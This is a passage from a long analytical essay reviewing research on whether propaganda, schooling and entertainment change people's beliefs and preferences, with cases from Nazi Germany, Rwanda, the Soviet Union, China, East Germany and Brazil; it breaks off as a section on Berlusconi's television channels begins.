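Between 1926 and 1928 a regulation kept politics off German radio, and stations broadcast concerts, lectures, sport and the weather. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, campaigned against it on the air. From then on the government used radio to defend itself and kept the Nazis off almost completely. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the March election he gave 16 radio speeches, his first, and the Nazis kept every other party except their coalition partner off the air.

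Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts and compared those with strong and weak reception as the content of broadcasts changed. Much of Germany is flat, so they had to rely on distance from transmitters, as well as hills, for differences in reception. This is a weakness, because transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway. The researchers therefore adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, religion, occupation and how each district had voted in 1924, before radio reached the general public.

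| Outcome | Whose message was on the air | Estimated effect of radio |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote, 1928 | Nobody's | None that they could detect |
| Nazi vote, September 1930 | Weimar government's | 18.2% instead of 22.3% |
| Nazi vote, March 1933 | Nazis' | 43.9% instead of 41.0% |
| New Nazi party members, early 1933 | Nazis' | 58% would not have joined without radio |
| Letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, 1935–38 | Nazis' | 22% more for each standard deviation of signal |
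| Deportations of Jews, 1933–42 | Nazis' | 21% more for each standard deviation of signal |

The first three rows are the best evidence that radio itself made the difference. While radio was apolitical, Nazi support did not differ between districts with good and poor reception. The Nazis then gained less in districts with good reception, and later gained more there. If those districts had simply been less inclined to vote Nazi, the gap should have appeared in 1928 and persisted in 1933. The reversal also appeared when Adena and colleagues used a single year's map of the signal throughout, so the spread of new transmitters does not explain it. But districts that had held out against the Nazis until 1932 had more voters left to win over in 1933, and some of those voters might have switched without hearing a broadcast.

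Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, seems to have exaggerated when he claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Radio had worked against Hitler for three years before he became chancellor. After that, it added about 3 percentage points to his party's vote, which mattered because the Nazis and their nationalist partners together won only about 52%.

The democratic government's broadcasts also look more persuasive than the Nazis' first campaign. The estimated persuasion rate was 36.8% for the government in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis in 1933, though both figures depend on a guess that four voters listened on each subscription. Voters could also follow the government's advice to reject the extremists by choosing any of several parties or staying at home, while the Nazis wanted votes for their own party. And the Nazis had only five weeks and aimed mainly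 at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

Germans voted by secret ballot, so the shift of 1933 was probably not just pretence. But it doesn't show what changed in listeners' minds. They may have come to want what Hitler wanted, believed his account of the Communist threat, or concluded that he now controlled the state and opposing him was hopeless. In those same weeks the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders.

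Party membership is harder to interpret. Radio reception made no difference to how many people joined in 1932, but it did from February 1933, when joining was a public act and a party card had suddenly become useful to anyone who wanted a government job. The 58% is also an extrapolation to a Germany without radio, and even the district with the fewest subscriptions had more than four per hundred households.

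### Where Nazi radio backfired

The last two rows of the table concern what ordinary Germans did to their Jewish neighbours. Adena and colleagues use deportations before 1942 to measure denunciation, because the historian Robert Gellately found that reports from local people prompted the vast majority of Gestapo cases against Jews. The average city had about 12 deportations in this period. Radio had no clear effect on the November 1938 attacks on synagogues. That fits the rest of the evidence, because party officials organised those attacks and largely carried them out.

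The effect of Nazi radio differed sharply between towns. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed their Jewish residents for the plague and massacred them, while other towns with Jewish communities had no pogroms. Earlier research had found that the towns with medieval pogroms remained more antisemitic in the twentieth century. In those towns, the effect of Nazi radio on letters and deportations was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In the towns without pogroms, each standard deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

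This helps show whether the broadcasts changed people's opinions of Jews or only let antisemites know that nobody would punish them. If they had only done the latter, we would expect denunciations to rise where there were antisemites to encourage and stay the same elsewhere, but not to fall. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from persuasion, which backfired with people who found the message repellent or knew it was false. Such listeners may have thought worse of the regime and become more willing to hide a neighbour.

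A massacre in 1349 is a very indirect measure of what people thought in 1937, and the towns without one may have differed in other ways. But the broadcasts also had larger effects where more people had voted for a far-right antisemitic party in 1924, a much more recent measure. The effect of radio is harder to interpret in the hostile towns, where people already disliked Jews, than in the tolerant ones. It may have intensified the hatred or given people a reason to act on it.

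This fits poorly with a strong version of the view that those in power create the preferences they need. Several years of Nazi control of the radio did not make these towns alike and, if anything, the broadcasts made them more different. However, the measurements end before anyone raised entirely under Nazi rule could reach adulthood.

### Two uses of radio in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a private Rwandan station with close ties to Hutu extremists. Before and during the 1994 genocide, its presenters described the Tutsi minority as an enemy and encouraged listeners to kill them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimates how many people took part because of the broadcasts. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may have had good reception while another a few kilometres away had almost none. He calculated reception from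 the terrain and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes.

He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. Militia violence also increased in villages near those with good reception, and he estimates that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. An earlier version of the paper explains the results with a model in which broadcasts help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. A man who hears a call to attack expects others to join him, which makes taking part less risky.

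Participation in the killing is a behaviour, and several changes of mind could have led to it. A listener might have come to hate his neighbours, believed the station's warnings that Tutsi were about to attack him, or decided that the authorities now expected him to join in. The effect on neighbouring villages suggests that people did not need to hear the broadcasts themselves. This effect fits the coordination model, but also a simpler explanation in which militias that formed in one village walked to the next.

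Gordon Danning disputed the finding in a 2018 article that questioned whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. He argued that measures of media availability need to be checked against qualitative evidence. Yanagizawa-Drott had no village-by-village record of who listened, so his measure depends on how accurately the calculations reproduce reception in 1994. Even with perfect reception data, RTLM's effect would be hard to isolate, because a ridge that blocks its signal may also make a village harder for militias to reach or keep out other stations. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for features such as altitude and distance to roads, but he could not adjust for differences that nobody had measured.

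The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the station's importance in 2007, using interviews with perpetrators and evidence on the reach, timing and content of the broadcasts. Many perpetrators said other men had recruited them face to face. He concluded that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and mattered only in combination with the violence around it. The two findings are closer than they look, because if radio accounts for a tenth of the perpetrators, the other nine-tenths would have taken part without it. The indirect effect could well have worked through the face-to-face recruitment Straus describes.

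After the genocide, Rwanda's new government used radio to tell people to think of themselves as Rwandans rather than as Hutu or Tutsi. The economists Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand studied the effects in *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), again comparing places with good and poor reception. They could not rely on asking people about ethnicity, because the government had made the subject dangerous and everyone knew the approved answer.

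So Blouin and Mukand watched what people did. In one task, participants saw faces paired with statements and later tried to remember who had said what. People who think in ethnic terms tend to confuse two Hutu speakers more often than they confuse a Hutu with a Tutsi, so the researchers used these mistakes to measure how much attention participants paid to ethnicity. Participants also played games in which they could gain money by trusting a partner, and were offered a chance to meet people from the other group. Where radio reception was better, people paid less attention to ethnicity, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them.

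Of the studies of real broadcasts described here, this one comes closest to showing that propaganda changed how people think and not only what they say. Someone who wants to please the government can easily say that ethnicity does not matter, but she would have trouble faking a pattern of memory errors. Trust is more ambiguous evidence. A player may send more money because she likes Tutsi better, which is closer to a change in preferences, or because she now expects them to treat her fairly, which is a change in beliefs.

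### When propaganda and repression grow together

Rwandans in 1994 and Germans in the late 1930s heard hostile broadcasts while the authorities encouraged violence. A working paper by Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and Hans-Joachim Voth, which Gehlbach discusses in *Radio and Repression in Stalin’s Soviet Union*, suggests that persuasion can complement violence. Much of the theory of autocracy, including Guriev and Treisman's work, instead treats persuasion as a replacement for violence.

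Most Soviet households that had radio in this period listened through a loudspeaker wired to a local distributor, which picked up the broadcast over the air and carried a single station. The loudspeakers had no volume control, and many families, especially in communal apartments, switched them off at night. The long-wave signals that supplied the distributors travel along the ground and fade faster over some kinds of soil and rock than others. Mehmood and his co-authors use these differences to compare counties between 1920 and 1940. The secret police probably did not choose whom to arrest by how well the local soil conducted electricity, but soil can also affect farming, which was a major reason for persecution in those years.

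Each additional standard deviation of signal strength was associated with roughly 40% more arrests and a 20% higher execution rate among those arrested. The effects grew over time. After Stalin's death, officials overturned more of the sentences from places with strong signals, which Mehmood and his co-authors take as a sign that the extra repression was more often misdirected. Gehlbach is not sure this follows, because the people officials later cleared may have been no less "guilty" than the rest.

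Radio could have increased arrests in two ways. Daily broadcasts about spies and saboteurs may have convinced people that they worked beside one, and led them to report colleagues. The broadcasts may also have shown local police chiefs what Moscow expected, and led them to make enough arrests to satisfy it, even if nobody believed the claims about saboteurs. Mehmood and his co-authors emphasise that radio made repression easier to coordinate and monitor. They also found that where the signal was stronger, fewer people joined the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, and officers were more likely to lose their posts or rank. This suggests that radio put pressure on the police as well as on the public.

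The German evidence makes the first explanation more plausible, because denunciations there rose or fell depending on what listeners already thought of Jews. But no one has shown the same for Soviet listeners, and we can't tell from the number of arrests whether they resulted from persuaded neighbours or frightened officials.

Propaganda can also support repression by making it look justified. *Contesting Repression* describes an experiment that used real accounts of a July 2015 incident in which the Egyptian state used violence against the Muslim Brotherhood, an opposition movement. People who read the security forces' account became significantly more supportive of violent police tactics, while a human-rights organisation's account did not increase opposition to them. When people read both, the large effect of the official account disappeared, as the theory of informational autocracy would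 predict. If people had come to value police violence for its own sake, the second account would have been less likely to change their answers.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when viewers of one channel switch to another, which natural experiments with radio cannot show. They recruited several hundred regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative cable channel in the United States. They paid a randomly chosen group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a more liberal competitor, and used quizzes to check that they were watching. Although Fox is a private company and its viewers could always change channels, this is one of the few experiments to replace a large part of people's normal viewing for weeks.

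The viewers who switched learned things that Fox rarely covered. They were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe some people suffer from long Covid, and about 6 points more likely to think many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. Some attitudes changed too. The switchers were about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and about 11 points less likely to say the president should care more about violent protesters than the virus. They also became more likely to think Fox would hide bad news about Donald Trump.

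These people's views changed even though most of them were strong Republicans, which would be surprising if audiences rejected whatever contradicted their beliefs. Broockman and Kalla think the change happened mainly because each channel selects which facts to report. This is close to Lippmann's idea that officials can mislead people without lying to them. The support for postal voting may therefore have come from new information about the pandemic rather than new priorities. The change in what viewers wanted the president to work on looks more like a change in priorities, though people who learn that a disease is worse than they thought will also want him to spend more time on it.

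When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox, and most of the effects faded. The month of CNN may have had only a shallow influence, or Fox may have persuaded them back, which would be evidence that steady viewing matters. The difference hardly matters for a ruler who controls television, because he can keep his channel on the air.

The result may also help explain why Shirikov and Syunyaev's lessons in noticing bias left Putin's supporters no more worried about the war. Broockman and Kalla instead gave people a month of different coverage. It seems quite possible that knowing a source is biased does little to change people's minds if they still don't know what it has left out. Fear and patriotism may also explain the contrast, since Russia was at war.

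### Videos modelled on Chinese state news

Researchers have run far more experiments in China, mostly with short videos. For *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2020) made videos that closely resembled Chinese state television news and showed them to members of the public. Viewers moved towards the policy positions in the videos, and the effect was still present up to 48 hours later. According to the version published in 2022, the researchers chose issues on which the government had substantially changed its position. If the same state television style can move people towards a new position, they aren't just hearing what they already believe, as Shirikov's affirmation propaganda requires.

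Pan and colleagues also found that the effects did not depend on viewers' predispositions or characteristics. In Nazi Germany, by contrast, the same broadcasts had opposite effects in different towns, and in the Turkish experiments in *The Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*, supporters and opponents of President Erdoğan reacted differently. Pan and colleagues suggest that the content and format of their videos may explain the difference. Most people have no settled opinion on many policy questions, so a news report is less likely to contradict what they already think. People are much more likely to have settled opinions about a president they have lived under for twenty years, or about their Jewish neighbours.

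They measured stated policy preferences and attribute the result to persuasion. A person may say she favours a new law because the video convinced her that it will create jobs. But she may also have learned the new official position from the video and repeated it to be safe. The 48-hour delay makes it less likely that people were just repeating the last thing they had heard, but people could easily remember an official position for two days.

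The political scientists Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao tested propaganda that appeals to emotion in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022). They used real clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts, each with hundreds of thousands or millions of views. Many were about foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted up to a week. Some viewers acted on it by signing a petition. But the clips did not improve viewers' opinions of the government's performance or change their stated willingness to protest against the government.

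This is some of the better evidence for a change in what people want, since the clips affected viewers' feelings and behaviour as well as their answers. It is also a reason not to treat "support for power" as a single thing. The woman at the parade could watch these clips, become furious with Japan or the United States, and still think her own government had handled housing badly. The clips would help a ruler who needed her backing in a foreign crisis, but would do little to improve her opinion of him as an administrator.

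### Adding the experiments together

Pooling the many small experiments should give a steadier answer. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, reanalyses experiments on authoritarian propaganda. It finds propaganda similarly effective across a wide range of audiences and contexts, both at improving people's opinion of a regime's performance and at shifting their views on policy. Another conference paper pools 36 studies of whether Chinese propaganda persuades. Both papers have appeared only as short abstracts without effect sizes, so "effective" could mean a large shift or a barely noticeable one. A 2025 meta-analysis by Shuyuan Shen and Tianhong Yin covers 70 Chinese experiments. These projects probably share many experiments, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

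If the claim of similar effects holds up, it counts against the idea that propaganda works only on people who already agree with it. But the experiments that can be pooled are mostly short survey tests, and much of the evidence comes from China. None of them covers a case like the German towns where the audience found the message abhorrent.

Selective publication is another problem. Suppose 40 teams test a video that has no effect. By chance, about one of them will find a clearly positive result, and if journals publish only that result, readers will think the video works. *Mass media propaganda and social influence* warns that publication bias may heavily affect this literature and calls for researchers to measure it. Reanalysing the original data can correct mistakes in published experiments, but the experiments nobody wrote up will still be missing.

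### What these comparisons leave out

All of these studies compare people who received more of a message with people who received less, so they miss any effect that the two groups share. Suppose a ruler's radio broadcasts raise his support from 40% to 60% in towns that can hear them. Listeners tell relatives in other towns what they heard, newspapers print the same speeches, and support in towns without a signal rises from 40% to 55%. A researcher will find a gap of 5 points, although the campaign raised support by at least 15 points everywhere. Evidence from neighbouring villages in Rwanda suggests that effects do spread this way. They can also spread in the opposite direction. If people without a signal resent what they hear about the broadcasts, their support falls and the gap overstates how much the broadcasts persuaded listeners.

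Earlier exposure causes a similar problem in survey experiments. *Framing Foreign Aid* tested three arguments that Chinese state media use to justify spending abroad and found no effect on average. Support for foreign aid was already high, and the paper argues that after years of such stories, one more had little effect. That may be right, but we would expect the same result if the stories had never worked and Chinese people favoured foreign aid for other reasons.

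Experimenters also usually decide who watches. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen 2025) reports six survey experiments in which propaganda affected people differently when they had to watch it than when they chose to. Outside an experiment, few people have to watch a particular three-minute video to the end. German families chose whether to buy a radio, often for the music, and Soviet families could at least turn the loudspeaker off.

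Most experiments take place in quiet times, but rulers need support most in a crisis. *Twisted tongue* points out that citizens have more reason to examine what they hear during a crisis, so some theories predict that propaganda will be less effective. It reports an experiment from December 2022, when the Chinese government was abandoning the strict Covid controls that its media had defended for almost three years. Viewers who had spent weeks locked in their apartments already knew a good deal about the policy from experience.

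Propaganda can also work by changing what people expect others to do. In one survey experiment, Chinese internet users thought propaganda influenced other citizens more than themselves. They also believed it made others less willing to protest, and this belief made them less willing too. A study that measured only changes in each person's own opinion of the government would have missed this effect.

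Few of these studies measured beliefs and preferences separately. To do so for German radio, someone would have had to ask listeners in 1933 what they thought the Communists were planning, correct any mistakes, and see whether they still supported Hitler. Nobody did this, and records of votes and party membership don't show whether radio changed listeners' beliefs or their preferences.

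## Whether schools form lasting political loyalties

Most of the radio and video studies follow people for no more than a few years, and many of those people already had firm opinions. Schools get children earlier and keep them for much longer. Researchers can also question former pupils decades later, when the government that wrote the lessons has gone and nobody rewards them for repeating what they learned. If the woman at the parade absorbed her lessons at seven, some trace of them should remain when she is seventy.

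### Why states built schools

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that primary schooling usually spread before democracy, rather than in response to demand from voters. In Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before their countries became democracies. She argues that rulers built schools largely to teach the children of the poor to obey, and that they were most willing to pay for this after mass violence had frightened them.

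Her best-known case is Prussia. Peasants there rebelled in the 1740s and 1750s, and in 1763 Frederick II made primary school compulsory in the countryside. Reformers told him that pupils who learned to see obedience as right and useful would keep obeying when nobody could force them. He did not want schools to help peasants leave the land, and worried that children who learned too much would "rush off to the cities and want to become secretaries or clerks". His advisers proposed separate curriculums for town and country so that village children's lessons would not help them get city jobs, according to a passage from Paglayan's book quoted in Econlib's *Obedience School*.

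Neither war nor industry explains the Prussian law of 1763. Other scholars think that states built schools to produce soldiers, and the Seven Years War ended that same year, but Frederick had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. Prussia had not yet industrialised, and England, which led the Industrial Revolution, was behind the rest of Europe in primary schooling. Paglayan accepts that war with neighbours and industry mattered in other places and periods.

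She also compared enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. In the twelve that had a civil war under a non-democratic government, the share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from about 20% just before the war to 32% twenty years after it. She attributes about 11 percentage points to the war, using countries without a civil war to estimate what would have happened anyway. Banking crises had no such effect. But a country that has just had a civil war usually changes in many other ways too, and enrolment depends on parents as well as governments.

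Chile allows a closer test. In 1859 radicals in the northern mining province of Atacama led a revolt that the government struggled to defeat. Congress had failed to pass national school laws in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860, and the government then built schools mainly in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26% fewer schools without the revolt. The government does not seem to have been trying to appease the rebels, because they wanted the Church out of public affairs and the schools were Catholic. It does not seem to have been training miners either, because it built much less in neighbouring Coquimbo, which also had mines but whose rebels it had beaten easily. Popular demand is an unlikely explanation too, since school inspectors kept complaining that parents were indifferent.

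The schools could have been part of a broader expansion, since a government that has just retaken a province may send it more of everything, including judges and police. President Manuel Montt's speeches are better evidence of the motive. Before the war, he mentioned primary schools briefly and with satisfaction. A month after it ended, he told Congress that its most urgent task was to correct the "bad habits" of the masses through schooling.

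The United States fits Paglayan's theory less well. Education Next's review of her book, *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, points out that almost all white men could already vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools began. The country never adopted a national curriculum, and its civil war did not lead to a national school system. Southern states did set up schools after the war, but under pressure from newly enfranchised Black voters, which is much closer to popular demand. The Cato Institute's review, *Raised to Obey*, finds Paglayan's historical evidence powerful but says she blames indoctrination for too much of what happens in schools today.

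Paglayan's theory is about what rulers hoped to achieve, and she says explicitly that it does not imply they succeeded. After riots and risings in 1830–32, France's ruling regime, the July Monarchy, passed a law requiring every town to maintain a primary school. Enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by the end of the regime. A revolution overthrew it in 1848, when the law's first pupils were in their twenties.

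### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Nazi schools taught racial hatred in almost every subject, and the Hitler Youth continued the lessons after class. Its official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to race. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to measure how much of this hatred had lasted. The sample was 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents, who answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7.

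Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s did so, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or the decade after. The difference in the average across all seven questions was modest, with the 1930s group more hostile by 0.35 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

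These people probably meant what they said. By 1996 Germans had good reason to hide antisemitic opinions from an interviewer, so the true figures may be higher. It is less clear whether the lessons changed what these people wanted, because the three questions mostly measure beliefs about Jews. The seven-question average also includes how people would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family, which is closer to a preference.

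The pattern by age raises doubts about how much of this was due to school. Germans born in the 1920s spent more years in Nazi classrooms, so we would expect them to be at least as extreme as those born in the 1930s. The women born in the 1920s included unusually many committed antisemites, but the men did not. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own combat force, and died. They found fewer surviving men of that age in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

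A child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended and had hardly been to school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that small children already favour their own group. They also cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, later a senior Hitler Youth leader, who recalled a daily dose of nationalism at the age of five or six. His account is evidence that propaganda reached small children, but not that it did so in a classroom. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and often the loss of a father, any of which might have affected whom they blamed.

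Voigtländer and Voth found that the effect was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head, so they credit the schools and youth organisations. But every town had both, so comparing towns can't show which mattered more, nor can it show what the war added. To isolate the effect of the lessons, a researcher would need to compare children of the same age, in the same Hitler Youth troop, whose teachers taught different things.

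The comparison of towns is more informative about parents and neighbours. Between 1890 and 1912, long before Hitler took power, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran for parliament and won over 40% of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10%.

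Adena and colleagues found a similar amplification with Nazi radio, except that the broadcasts seemed to backfire in historically tolerant towns. The children in towns without antisemitic voters still moved in the direction the Nazis wanted, but less than children elsewhere. One explanation is that adults can compare a broadcast with opinions they already hold, while a seven-year-old has few. But the two studies measure tolerance and hostility differently, and some people will have moved to another town before the surveys, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks.

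### A new textbook in China

A Chinese reform comes much closer to isolating the effect of lessons. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years. Students who entered school one autumn used the old books for three years, while those who entered the next autumn used the new ones. Apart from the books, two such students in the same town would have had nearly the same childhood. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared students who entered before and after the change, using provinces that changed in other years to account for differences between year groups.

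The government had said openly that it wanted to shape students' beliefs. The new textbooks taught that the state's authority comes from the rule of law, that political participation is "orderly" only under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left alone cause instability and inequality. The college entrance exam covered the same material, so students had a strong reason to learn it.

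In spring 2013, Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Almost 95% picked out the cover of the textbook expected for their province and year of entry.

| What the government wanted | How students with the new books differed |
|---|---|
| More trust in officials | More trust, and less belief that bribery is common or works |
| Support for "socialist democracy" | Saw China as more democratic, and were warier of unrestrained democracy |
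| Support for a state-guided economy | More sceptical of free markets, and less likely to have bought stocks or bonds |
| A national identity shared by all ethnic groups | Slightly closer to the official view, but possibly by chance |
| More concern for the environment | No increase, and if anything a decrease |

Cantoni and colleagues suggest that the new textbooks failed to win students over to environmental protection because students saw it as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted. The books also didn't clearly make students more active in politics, though the youngest had hardly had a chance to vote.

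Students might only have learned what is safe to say. To guard against this, Cantoni and colleagues avoided exam-style questions and banned topics, and let students answer privately online. The answers don't look recited, since about 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5. Among students taught from the new books, 3 was still the most common answer, but the share answering 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. The effect was no larger among more cautious students, who had the most reason to recite. Students could still have adjusted their answers slightly towards the official line, and such an adjustment would be about as large as the shift from 3 to 4.

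These students knew that the Party had approved their textbooks, and they could read other views online. Like Putin's supporters watching Channel One, they seem to have learned from a source they knew was biased. But most of what changed was their beliefs, such as how honest they thought officials were, rather than what they wanted. Their answers on whether a market economy or democracy is always preferable come closest to measuring wants, but even these could have changed because the students had read new claims about how markets and elections work.

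The students had left high school less than four years earlier, so the survey can't show whether the effect lasts. It also compares one Party textbook with another, and someone who had never taken a politics course might differ from both groups far more than the groups differ from each other. Peking University admits the students who are best at absorbing textbooks but also has a liberal reputation, so it is hard to guess whether the average pupil would have changed more or less.

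### What East Germans went on wanting

The division of Germany provides better evidence on lasting preferences. East Germans lived under communism until 1990 and then joined a capitalist democracy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for economic self-interest. The difference was greater among older people, who had spent longer under communism.

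The survey asked whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to choose mainly or only the state. A person can know exactly what each system costs and still prefer one, so the survey measures what people want about as directly as any study in this field does.

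Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and calculated that it would take one to two generations to close. Researchers later repeated the analysis with answers from 2017 and found that it was closing much more slowly. On care for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points and had narrowed by only 1.5 in fifteen years. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close. This figure should not be treated as a forecast, but it shows how sensitive such estimates are to which years the data cover. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, since individuals followed throughout the survey hardly converged.

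Some economists object that eastern and western Germany already differed before 1949, and that many people who disliked communism left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If so, part of the gap did not come from communist teaching. Earlier differences and migration explain less well why the gap is larger among people who lived longer under the regime.

It is hard to say how much of the gap schools produced. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, the NBER's summary of a paper it issued, mentions the teaching of communism in schools as one possible cause. But East Germans also spent decades with state jobs and state pensions, and may have come to prefer what they were used to. Many then lost their jobs in the 1990s, and higher unemployment in the eastern states accounts for some, but not all, of the gap.

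East Germans who grew up after the Wall fell went to schools that no longer taught communism. Among people born in the 1990s, having a parent from the East was associated with a stronger preference for state provision on two of the five questions, while being born in the East made no clear difference. This part of the sample had fewer than 900 people, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that parents can pass a preference on to their children after schools stop teaching it.

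Even East Germans who took part in the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989–90 were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide, and the difference was clear on four of the five questions. They had helped to bring down the government but still wanted something it had taught them to expect. By Lukes's test of consent they rejected the regime, yet it may well have shaped their preferences. A ruler who shapes what people want therefore does not necessarily gain their loyalty, since they may decide that someone else would satisfy those wants better.

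### When schooling backfires

Schooling can also strengthen the loyalty it is meant to weaken. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools, hoping to assimilate the children of German immigrants. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka compared children who were of school age under the bans with older ones and with those in states without bans. The affected children were later less likely to volunteer for the American forces in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their own children distinctly German names.

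People chose whether to volunteer, whom to marry and what to name their children many years later, and these choices had consequences for their lives, so they are better evidence of identity than survey answers. The decision not to volunteer is slightly ambiguous, because a man might be a loyal American and still not want to fight his relatives. Marriages and children's names are harder to explain by anything other than identity.

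Fouka's explanation is that parents more than made up for the ban by working harder to pass on their identity at home. The effects were larger where the Lutheran church, which many German families attended, was more influential. American Catholics did something similar on a much larger scale. As the Cato Institute reviewer recounts, many thought the public schools too Protestant and hostile to use in good conscience. Catholics built their own system, which taught more than 12% of American schoolchildren at its peak in the mid-1960s.

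German parents under the Nazis had far less room to counter school lessons at home. The Hitler Youth was compulsory, and a child might repeat to others what her parents said. Heck wrote that children of his generation never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their own opposition, and that few were. So hostile lessons seem most likely to backfire when parents object to them and can safely teach something else. Objection alone may not be enough, which would explain why Nazi schooling had some effect even in towns with no history of antisemitic voting.

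A lesson's effect probably also depends on what a child must give up to accept it. Under the ban, German-American children learned that something about their own families was unwelcome. The Chinese textbooks encouraged students to think better of officials most of them had never met, which required no sacrifice at home. But Fouka studied a prohibition, which gave children no new doctrine to believe. A state that had kept German lessons and filled them with praise of America might have had more success.

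## Whether entertainment and censorship shape what people want

Schoolbooks and news broadcasts usually tell people something about politics, but entertainment and censorship may shape what people want without doing so. A soap opera that never mentions the government may change viewers' desires by showing them other ways to live, and censorship may leave people with little curiosity about what they are missing.

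### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil's birth rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never adopted a policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraception was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. The most popular programmes were evening soap operas called *novelas*, nearly all made by one network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of these novelas. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. This may be partly because a plot usually followed four or five families, and large families would have needed too many characters.

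Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare births before and after it arrived while allowing for the national decline. A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year averaged about 9%, and it was 0.6 percentage points lower in areas with the signal. That is about the same as the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect of the signal was larger in poorer and less educated households. Globo tended to reach richer areas first, where women already had fewer children, but births began to fall faster only after the signal arrived.

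La Ferrara and colleagues looked for signs that the novelas themselves, rather than television in general, had this effect. In 33% of areas with the signal, the twenty most popular names for children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% of areas without it. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no detectable effect on births. Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to the leading characters. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and the comparison of names includes just 47 areas without the signal.

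Parents who name a baby after a character are showing a preference, since no fact makes one name more correct than another. Having fewer children is more ambiguous, because a viewer might have loved children as much as before but concluded that small families live better. In an earlier study, women who used pictures to portray families made television families small, rich and happy, and ordinary families poorer, larger and unhappy. Still, few people would have fewer children to please an interviewer, so the effect on births is some of the best evidence that fiction can change private choices. It explains only a small part of Brazil's decline, however. The average number of births per woman of childbearing age fell by about 0.6 between 1970 and 1991, and Globo's arrival in an area lowered it by about 0.03.

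No ruler gained from this. The military government that took power in 1964 had promoted Globo to build a national identity and control political information, but it was much more interested in settling remote areas to protect the borders than in family planning, and smaller families did not help settle them. Several of Globo's writers were in political trouble with the regime and hoped to use their plots to spread new values.

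### Berlusconi's channels before he entered politics

Entertainment television may have helped Silvio Berlusconi politically in Italy. He built up a private network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s and became prime minister in 1994. In the mid-1980s, light entertainment and films filled about 90% of Mediaset's airtime, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half its time to news and education.

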